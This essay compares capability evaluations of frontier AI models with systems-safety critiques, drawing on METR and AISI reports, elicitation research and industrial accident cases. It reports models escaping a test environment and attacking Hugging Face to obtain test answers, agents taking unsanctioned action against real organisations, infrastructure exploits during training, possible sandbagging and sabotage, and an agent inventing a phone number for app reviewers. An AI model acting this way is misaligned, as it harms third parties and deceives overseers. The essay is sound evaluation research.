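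Even for weapons and hacking, the argument works only if a test can show that a model lacks an ability. But a model may fail a test only because the evaluators did not know how to bring out its best performance. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps greatly improved its performance. Strong models pose a different problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities.

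### Testing before release

Many safety researchers and funders put capability evaluations first because developers can run them before releasing a model, and some of the feared harms cannot be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. An engineered virus would be even harder to contain. Evidence gathered after such a harm may inform the next release decision, but it comes too late to change the one that led to the harm.

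Shevlane and colleagues want testing to start well before release. Developers would study smaller models for early signs of danger before a large training run, then test the new model at regular intervals during training. At that stage they can still change the data or the training method, train a weaker model, or stop. After release, millions of people may rely on the product, and customers and investors will resist if the developer tries to withdraw it.

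David Collingridge described the general problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can still change it easily, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that change is slow and expensive. A government in 1900 could easily have put strict limits on cars, but it could hardly have foreseen traffic deaths on today's scale or the effect of exhaust gases on the climate. Later governments knew about both, but by then people had built their cities around roads.

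Capability evaluations reduce the dilemma but do not remove it. They give a developer some information early enough to act on, but that information is about the model, and much of what is missing is about people and institutions. Whether to act early or wait for better evidence depends on whether mistakes can be corrected. If a chatbot turns out to give students poor explanations, its developer can improve it next month, so waiting for a good study does relatively little harm. If a mistake could lead to a pandemic, weaker evidence before release is more useful than excellent evidence afterward.

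Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, and gradual release follows the same idea. Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers begin with a small deployment, monitor it, and expand access as evidence of safety accumulates. They note that users may find applications no evaluator anticipated. Under this plan, developers run capability tests first but start observing real use soon afterwards, which can lead them to restrict the model again.

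Events in July 2026 exposed a weakness in testing models before release. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain solutions to the test. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) reported that OpenAI called it the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. One of the models was a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a rule requiring evaluation before release would not have applied to it.

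OpenAI had switched off safeguards to estimate the models' maximum ability, which made the test more informative but also more dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute had given the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a badly managed test for self-proliferation could cause actual proliferation.

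These incidents do not make early testing a mistake, because without it the models would have had the same abilities and OpenAI would have known less about them. But the incidents suggest that the important moment comes before release, when a developer first gives a capable model tools and a network connection. Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that developers might also need to evaluate highly capable models before using them internally. Early evidence also helps only if people act on it. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training had exploited OpenAI's shared infrastructure weeks before the attack, and the company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training.

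### The worst outcomes and expected harm

Many supporters of capability evaluations reason from the size of the harm. If p is the probability of an event and L the loss it would cause, then

expected harm = p × L.

An unlikely catastrophe can outweigh a long list of common harms. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an event that would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, the same as an accident that is certain to kill 10,000. A fund that wants to prevent as much harm as possible might therefore reasonably look at catastrophes first. Coefficient Giving directed its call at "global catastrophic risks", which it defines as risks of enormous harm, such as threats to billions of lives. It wanted benchmarks for AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision, because it thinks most of the catastrophic risks it worries about come from them.

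Supporters also point out that concern about such outcomes is common among experts. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. But "plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one. If one person puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, their estimates of expected harm differ by a factor of 1,000. A capability test can narrow that range by showing whether a model has a necessary ability, but most of the disagreement may concern other things, such as how many people would try to use it.

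There is also a gap between the importance of a harm and the value of a particular test. An evaluation prevents harm only if it changes what somebody does, so its benefit is closer to

p × L × r,

where r is the share of the expected harm that the evaluation removes. For engineered pathogens, r might be substantial, since a warning could lead a developer to add safeguards. For some other extreme harms it could be close to zero. The definition of "extreme" in Shevlane and colleagues includes a significant erosion of public discourse and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. Much of that could happen through the combined effect of many systems and institutions, which makes it the kind of structural risk that the paper leaves out. A person who feared these outcomes most could accept the argument from expected harm and still want to fund systemic studies first.

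### One result for many uses

A general-purpose model may end up in thousands of products, and nobody can run a user study for each of them. But a model that can find flaws in software has that skill whether a bank, a school or a games company builds a product on it. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, share the same weights, so one set of tests of underlying ability informs decisions about both.

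Shevlane and colleagues used this point to argue against relying only on rules for "high-risk" applications, such as those in the draft EU AI Act of the time. A sufficiently dangerous model could pose a risk even in a product that looks harmless, so they wanted regulators to assess both the application and the model. It is harder to cover many settings with user studies. An effect found among British adults paid to discuss politics may not hold for teenagers on a companion app in Brazil.

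But an ability that carries over from one setting to another is not equally dangerous in each. CSIS compares the path to a harmful outcome to a ladder leading up to a gate. People start with some of the rungs, such as money, equipment, expertise or access, and AI may add more. The same model could complete the ladder for a well-equipped laboratory and leave a novice far below the gate. Someone who used it to learn how to enrich uranium would still need a centrifuge, and someone who used it to write propaganda would still need an audience that trusts the source.

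A test of hacking ability shows how much can depend on the setting. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, an earlier Anthropic model attempted a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so. However, it already had access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Estimating risk from that result would require knowing how many hospitals and companies have weak defences and how quickly their staff would react.

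CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model, which would take a series of uplift studies. A capability test narrows down which of these studies are worth doing, since there is no need to study how criminals would use a skill the model lacks.

### Cheap repetition and comparison

Once a capability test exists, evaluators can run it on every new model under nearly the same conditions. On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps in the network simulation, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. In a study with human participants, by contrast, differences between the groups of participants could hide differences between the models.

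Repeated tests also show how fast abilities are growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete by themselves. If that length doubles every d months, then after t months it is

length = starting length × 2^(t/d).

In November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, although it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster one. Trends like these give network defenders and governments some warning of what is coming, whereas an annual user study would very likely have missed the change.

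The comparison works only while the test is hard enough. AISI expects that simulated networks without defences will soon fail to distinguish between the strongest models, and plans to build defended ones. Benchmarks in other fields have also become outdated quickly. Coefficient Giving cites FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Leading models scored below 2% when it came out, but an OpenAI model had scored 25% by the time of the 2025 funding call. The funder therefore asked for tasks that would take world-class human experts days or longer. Such tasks are easy to rerun, but writing and checking them takes a lot of work, and they may not stay useful for long.

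Cheap tests can also fail to measure the outcome that matters. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with no safety training could plan and run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. The test appeared saturated. Its targets were also simulated, so, as with ImpactBench, a high score does not show that the model can manipulate real people.

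Publishing a test lets everyone compare results, but developers may then train on it, deliberately or by accident. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate training on tests to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars performed well in official emissions tests but not on the road. They suggest keeping some tests private, although that makes it harder for outsiders to check how the scores came about.

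### Agreeing on a threshold

If-then commitments need a way to tell when the "if" has come true. A company might promise that if its model can do the work of a top AI research team, it will pause training until it has better security. Without a test of that ability, no one could tell when the promise applied. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Coefficient Giving says that such commitments and other forms of regulation both rely on accurate evaluations.

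Such promises are attractive because experts disagree so much about the future that a policy requiring agreement on a date would be delayed for a long time. The funding call cites a 2023 survey in which machine learning experts estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do everything people do. The median answer was 2048 for all tasks and 2120 for all occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 72-year gap suggests that even the individual forecasts were not very stable.

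An if-then commitment does not require a forecast. Someone who expects AI to automate research within three years can support a threshold because it will soon apply. A sceptic can support the same threshold because they expect that it will never apply and so will impose no burden. This is what Coefficient Giving means when it calls the approach "compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress". Open Philanthropy added in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum that many disagreements about risk are really disagreements about what AI will be able to do. Some people doubt that humans could lose control of AI because they doubt that AI will ever be good at long-term planning. Better tests could show which side is right, or at least what exactly they disagree about.

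If-then commitments can also use tests that involve people. A company could promise to add safeguards if an uplift study found that novices did much better with the model's help, and CB-1 already describes help given to a person. Capability tests have a practical advantage, however, because a developer can run them quickly enough to fit its release schedule.

A more serious difficulty is that people can agree on a threshold because it is vague or distant, then disagree when a model gets close to it. Companies generally write their own thresholds, interpret the evidence and can change the wording. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new weapons. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds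 and more on overall assessments of risk. A revision can correct a badly written threshold, and an overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold leaves out. But a promise that depends on overall judgement is harder for outsiders to enforce, and it loses some of the clarity that allowed people with different expectations to support it.

Some frameworks are also weak at an earlier step, risk modelling. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 11% for this. The company had set a threshold for models that give people "material uplift" towards weapons, but had not described step by step how that help would lead to harm. Without such a description, it is hard to know which tests would show that a model had crossed the threshold.

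A commenter on the forum announcement went much further. He called the companies' safety frameworks "safety-washing" and thought better evaluations would merely serve an ineffective form of governance. He also argued that tests like Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and RE-Bench, which measures AI research skills, could not support any conclusion relevant to a decision. Open Philanthropy's representative replied that companies were not the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks should not govern how companies release models in the long term. The representative defended the two benchmarks as useful but imperfect evidence about abilities central to some threats, and agreed that tests would need to be harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

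The reply answers the charge of safety-washing only if governments eventually set thresholds themselves, or at least act on the results. Coefficient Giving wanted to pay for better tests because it worried that current evaluation practice "isn't mature enough" for the role that companies and governments expected it to play.

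## Can capability evaluations rule danger out?

A model cannot cause harm through an ability it lacks, but a low test score shows that the ability is missing only if the test would have revealed it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that current evaluations, however thorough, cannot establish that a model lacks an ability. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

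### Lower and upper bounds

A model that breaks into a test network has at least that much ability, but a failed attempt does not establish an upper bound on what the model can do, because somebody else might get the same model to succeed.

Let M be all the possible ways of using a model, including every prompt, tool and amount of computing time, and let s(m) be its score when someone uses it in way m. Its full ability is the best of these scores:

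ability = max s(m), over all m in M.

Evaluators can try only some of these ways, a smaller set T, so what they measure is

measured ability = max s(m), over all m in T ≤ ability.

Adding a method to T can raise the measured ability but cannot lower it. Barnett and Thiergart mainly argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell how large the remaining gap is.

The lower bound has limits too. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a cybersecurity test will probably do about as well on similar questions, but it may do worse at real attacks, which differ from test questions.

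### How elicitation changes the result

Barnett and Thiergart's best example concerns buffer overflows, software flaws that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and feeds back the results of its actions. With the new scaffolding, the model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

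Repeated attempts matter most when success is rare. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an evaluator who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who makes 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Evaluators also limit how long a model may work, often by capping the number of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Until late 2025 these limits made little difference, because most models got stuck early. In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, which also runs cyber evaluations, reported that this had changed. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that recent models could make productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.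 Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget B:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(B).

Each doubling of the token budget therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 5.4 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens, and the next 5.4 would take 200 million.

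A single run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so cost is not yet a good reason to use a small token budget. The expense comes from running many tasks many times. AISI also warned that its samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely and that it had tested only cyber tasks.

The institute later extended the work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the token budget affects a model's time horizon. The time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. If a company had promised extra safeguards at a horizon of eight hours,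 whether the promise applied would have depended on the budget used in the test.

The token budget also affected how fast progress appeared to be. AISI's February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time came from tests limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. Tests with a fixed budget can therefore underestimate each generation of models by more than the last, even though they seem like the fairest way to compare them.

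However, the same research is a partial answer to Barnett and Thiergart. AISI treats a score as a lower bound if performance is still rising when the test stops, which implies that a flat curve is more informative. Evaluators could therefore keep raising the budget until the curve flattens, and then have some reason to think they had found a ceiling. On HealthBench, a health care benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. But any ceiling would apply only to the method tested. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 5% to 71% with new scaffolding, not just a bigger budget.

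A model can fail an evaluation for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested, so the final score alone can be misleading. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the part of the exercise that involved ordinary office computers.

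### What a failed test is worth

A failed test can still be useful evidence without being proof. Suppose evaluators think there is a probability P(C) that a model has a dangerous ability, and that if it does, their test will reveal it with probability e. Assuming the test never gives a false alarm, the probability that the model has the ability after failing the test is

P(C | failed) = P(C)(1 − e) / [P(C)(1 − e) + 1 − P(C)].

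| Probability before the test | Chance the test would reveal the ability | Probability after a failed test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 2% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 60% | 90% | 13% |
| 60% | 50% | 43% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about e. Supporters of capability testing think e is high, at least for a careful evaluator, while Barnett and Thiergart think nobody knows what e is. The table also shows why a model's failure on the same test was more reassuring a few years ago, when few people expected models to have the ability.

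For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could work in principle, because evaluators only need to find everything an attacker could get a model to do. Evaluators also have some advantages over attackers. For example, they can use versions without safety training and can train a model specifically for the dangerous task. These advantages might be enough against amateurs, but perhaps not against a state, and they largely disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights.

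Even an attacker with little expertise could get more out of a model than a cautious laboratory does, simply by spending more on tokens. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. AISI notes that this increase in budget requires no particular technical skill.

Barnett and Thiergart are much more pessimistic about models that pursue harmful aims of their own, because such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit. Models may also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform. Extra training can sometimes reveal a hidden ability, but it needs examples of the right behaviour, and people cannot supply examples of an attack that nobody has invented.

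Developers could try to anticipate these problems by testing for precursors, which are easier skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. The gap between the two is a "safety buffer". If the dangerous task takes a person 16 times as long as the precursor task, the length of tasks that models can complete must double four times to cover the gap. That gives developers 32 months of warning if each doubling takes 8 months, but only about 19 if each takes 4.7. Barnett and Thiergart describe a case with no warning, in which a single improvement, such as better scaffolding, gives a model both skills at once.

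### When models pass the tests

If a model fails an easy task, a developer can rule out its being able to do a harder, dangerous one. Once the developer's models pass the easy task, the test is saturated and no longer provides this evidence of safety. A pass doesn't show that a model is dangerous, though, because the easy task isn't itself dangerous.

Developers began to face this problem publicly in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it said it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do so either, but it added stricter safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI did much the same in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs software. Both companies risked adding unnecessary safeguards, which is reasonable when the alternative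 is to risk helping someone make a weapon.

Precaution is harder when it would mean slowing down research, and in February 2026 Anthropic instead argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in some field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also left out the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research well before it automated all of it.

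METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR reasoned similarly in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) about the danger that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or its developer's work, basing its confidence partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. This reasoning is sensible, but it gives up the advantage of having the evidence before release.

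Specialist evaluators have had the same difficulty. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview for its 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* describes a similar problem with AISI's cyber tests. With a token limit, the tests understate what models can do, but without one, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a meaningful time horizon.

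The obvious remedy is harder tasks. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended ones, but according to its title, abilities relevant to AI research still "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also reported the result on evaluation design. Models still do such work badly, but computers can't check it automatically, so the new tests are slower and depend more on judgement than the ones they supplement.

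### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful aims that their developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. It supported this rating with several claims. The first was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the skill to do harm without anyone noticing. Others concerned how likely the models were to have harmful aims, and whether monitoring and other safeguards would limit the damage if they did.

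In October, three METR researchers examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

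The review was fairly lightweight, since METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

Independent reviewers who weighed everything Anthropic offered still found limited ability the most convincing reason to think its models were safe. This is good evidence for supporters of capability evaluations. Studies of users could not easily have replaced evidence of limited ability, because a model skilled at hiding its actions might leave little for researchers to find.

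But limited ability is also the reason most likely to disappear. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), suggests that the remaining safety margin may be small. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had much better access for this review, including a private version of the risk report and extensive other data.

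When a model's abilities no longer rule out a harm, the developer has to show that the model won't use them harmfully or that safeguards will stop it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, doubts that anyone can yet show this convincingly. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can.

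In a June progress report, METR (2026) proposed periodic assessments of a whole company, which it called much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release. Company-wide assessments could cover unreleased models, like the research prototype in the Hugging Face attack, and how staff use them. Evaluators would still need some way to measure what those models can do.

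### Open-world evaluations

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain that a benchmark can overstate ability because a task precise enough to score automatically is also precise enough to train for. It can also understate ability when an agent fails for an incidental reason, such as being blocked by a CAPTCHA.

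Their remedy is the open-world evaluation, in which an AI agent attempts a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. Evaluators run one or a few tasks, may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, and read the detailed record of its actions instead of relying on a score. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents build a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run. Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and money.

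In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Benchmarks already test programming, but this agent also had to write a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get through the company's review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some login details. The experiment cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on developing the app, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review.

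The record of the agent's actions showed that it had given Apple's reviewers a made-up phone number, which a pass mark would have hidden. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because agents may soon be able to flood app stores with submissions. This test of an agent's capabilities therefore gave useful advance notice of a social problem.

Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations help establish the "upper bound" of what agents can achieve, by which they mean the best performance an agent can reach with enough money and help. This differs from the guaranteed ceiling that Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators cannot find. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, an open-world evaluation raises the lower bound. It makes evaluators less likely to mistake an incidental failure for inability, but if an agent fails even with help, someone with a better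 method might still succeed.

The drawback is that these evaluations are hard to repeat. With only one or a few runs, chance can matter more than the difference between two agents, so evaluators can't use the results to rank models. A single success also shows that something is possible, but not how often it would happen. Different groups may set up the same task too differently to compare their results, and an agent that repeats it a year later may find the solution online. Evaluators need expertise to judge the results, and they may miss important events in records that can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

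Human help makes it harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want evaluators to document every intervention, publish the records where possible, and report costs. They present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, which remain better for comparing models and tracking trends. An if-then commitment would be hard to tie to an open-world test. A company that had promised new safeguards once an agent could publish an app unaided would have had to decide whether the forgotten login details meant the promise did not yet apply.

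## Why do others hold that safety cannot be judged from the model alone?

Critics who draw on safety engineering think safety is a property of the whole system of technology, people and organisations in which a model operates. In their view, even evaluators who could elicit everything a model can do would not know whether it was safe, because some of the information they need lies outside the model.

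### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this argument from industrial accidents. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) describes a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions to make the software sound an alarm and leave every setting unchanged if anything in the plant went wrong. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and left the settings unchanged, as programmed. But catalyst had just entered the reactor and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated and released its contents into the atmosphere.

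No component had failed. The software would have passed any test against its specification, and more reliable parts would not have prevented the accident. Leveson calls accidents that arise from the way working parts interact "system accidents", a term she takes from Charles Perrow.

Safety therefore differs from reliability, which Leveson defines as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but its safety depends on the plant around it. Leveson's *Safety-III*, a later paper on healthcare, compares firing a gun away from yourself in an empty desert, which is safe, with firing it in a crowded shopping centre, which is not. The gun is equally reliable in both places.

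Engineers have long studied complicated things by taking them apart, and this often works. According to Leveson, it works only if taking the whole apart does not distort the property being studied, the results for the parts add up to a result for the whole, and the interactions between parts are well known and fairly simple. She thinks modern systems that combine software, people and organisations seldom meet these conditions.

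Such systems also change over time. Before the 1984 disaster at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, the company had eliminated refrigeration, put off maintenance and reduced the workforce. No single decision made the plant dangerous. A worker left out a safety disk while washing pipes, but Leveson argues that by then some other small error would otherwise have set off the accident. An inspection some years earlier could have correctly found the plant safe and still provided little evidence about its safety in 1984.

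Leveson calls it "still necessary" to understand individual components, and wants systems analysis to add to that work rather than replace it.

### From chemical plants to AI

Weidinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to generative AI. They trace part-by-part safety analysis to industries that handled hazardous materials in constrained settings, and consider it unfit for systems in which people and software interact freely. They treat a capability score as a proxy for harm that people experience elsewhere, so their framework adds layers for users and for society. They also think developers can often control even complex interactions between people and software.

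Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology takes the argument further, based partly on evidence of past harm. Dobbe (2022) explains in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that a developer can adjust a predictive policing model until its outputs meet some measure of fairness. But the bias returns if officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police and the developer retrains the model on those arrests. A test of the first version's outputs could not have detected this later bias.

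Dobbe's most serious case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. Many families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income, which a test of the model alone might have revealed. But the authorities also did not understand what a false accusation would do to a family, and the families lacked proper ways to contest one. A lower error rate would have reduced the number of families wrongly accused, but not the harm to each of them.

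In both cases the AI was a narrow tool inside one kind of institution, so an investigator could find out how people used it. That is harder with general-purpose models. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a 2025 response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, argues that developers keep confusing safety with reliability. Reliability isn't enough for safety, since an accurate facial recognition system can help somebody persecute a minority more efficiently. It isn't always necessary either. AI weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but airlines can use them safely because live measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes.

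Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler, specialised models. His premises support a weaker conclusion. If safety depends on context, nobody can certify a model once for every use, but a hospital could still study one use of a general-purpose model and find it acceptably safe. To rule that out, he relies on another of Leveson's ideas, the "curse of flexibility": software has no physical limits to keep it simple, so people can build systems too complex for anyone to understand. That is a reason for caution with large models in any setting, and would apply even if safety were a property of the model.

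In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) reach a similar position with a different argument. They focus mainly on misuse and argue that a model can lack the information needed to recognize it. A phishing email may just tell the recipient that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

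They find the same pattern in other kinds of misuse. Most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions. True but misleading posts can do more damage than false ones, so a propagandist doesn't need falsehoods. In research they cite on vaccine hesitancy, the misleading posts had 50 times the effect of the false ones. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

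Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They also think their argument applies less strongly to problems like bias. They advise putting most defences where attackers use a model's output, for instance in email scanners, and measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. In 2024 they judged that open models added little marginal risk in finding software vulnerabilities automatically. That judgement predates models such as Mythos Preview, and marginal risk has to be measured again as models become more capable.

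They would still have red teams test models for dangerous abilities, to give defenders early warning of what attackers can now do. They would give the job to outsiders, because a developer that built the best possible hacking system on its own model might have to admit that it was knowingly selling something useful to criminals. These tests are capability evaluations, but the results go to the people who run defences, and nobody treats them as a certificate that the model is safe.

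### What the premises support

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether a model causes harm depends on how it interacts with users, other software and institutions.
2. Nobody can reliably predict those interactions by examining the model alone.
3. A claim that a model is safe is a claim about what happens when people use it.
4. So tests of the model alone cannot show that it is safe.

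Most supporters of capability evaluations accept that harm depends on interactions. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nobody can predict those interactions from the model, which is truer for some harms than for others. A gun without a firing pin can't shoot anyone anywhere. Similarly, if a model lacks an ability that an attack requires, an evaluator can rule out that attack without studying the attackers. But the safety of a chatbot that gives health advice depends almost entirely on what patients ask and what they do with the answers.

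Even whether a model lacks an ability depends partly on context, though. GPT-4 Turbo exploited few software flaws until Project Naptime's engineers connected it to better tools. The ability came from the model and the tools together, so an evaluator who wants to rule out an attack has to test the model with the tools an attacker would give it.

The argument also doesn't settle whether studies of use should come first. Its supporters would have to show that another month of those studies would prevent more harm than another month of capability tests. The accidents Leveson describes can't establish that, because a test may be insufficient and still be the most useful one to run next.

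### Present harms and ordinary abilities

One argument against a capability-first order that does bear on priority is that people whom AI is already harming have a claim on attention now. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that the goal of AI risk management should be to prevent realised harms, and that this work has drifted away from protecting the public. Present harms have identifiable victims, and researchers can check whether a remedy works, which nobody can yet do for a catastrophe that has not occurred.

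Those who reason from expected harm reply that a future loss may be large enough to outweigh these advantages. The 2025 paper *What Is AI Safety?* argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions between kinds of harm. By that standard, bias, misinformation and privacy belong in AI safety as much as loss of control does, but harms that exist today don't automatically take priority. Their presence matters when it makes them easier to measure or prevent, as it often does.

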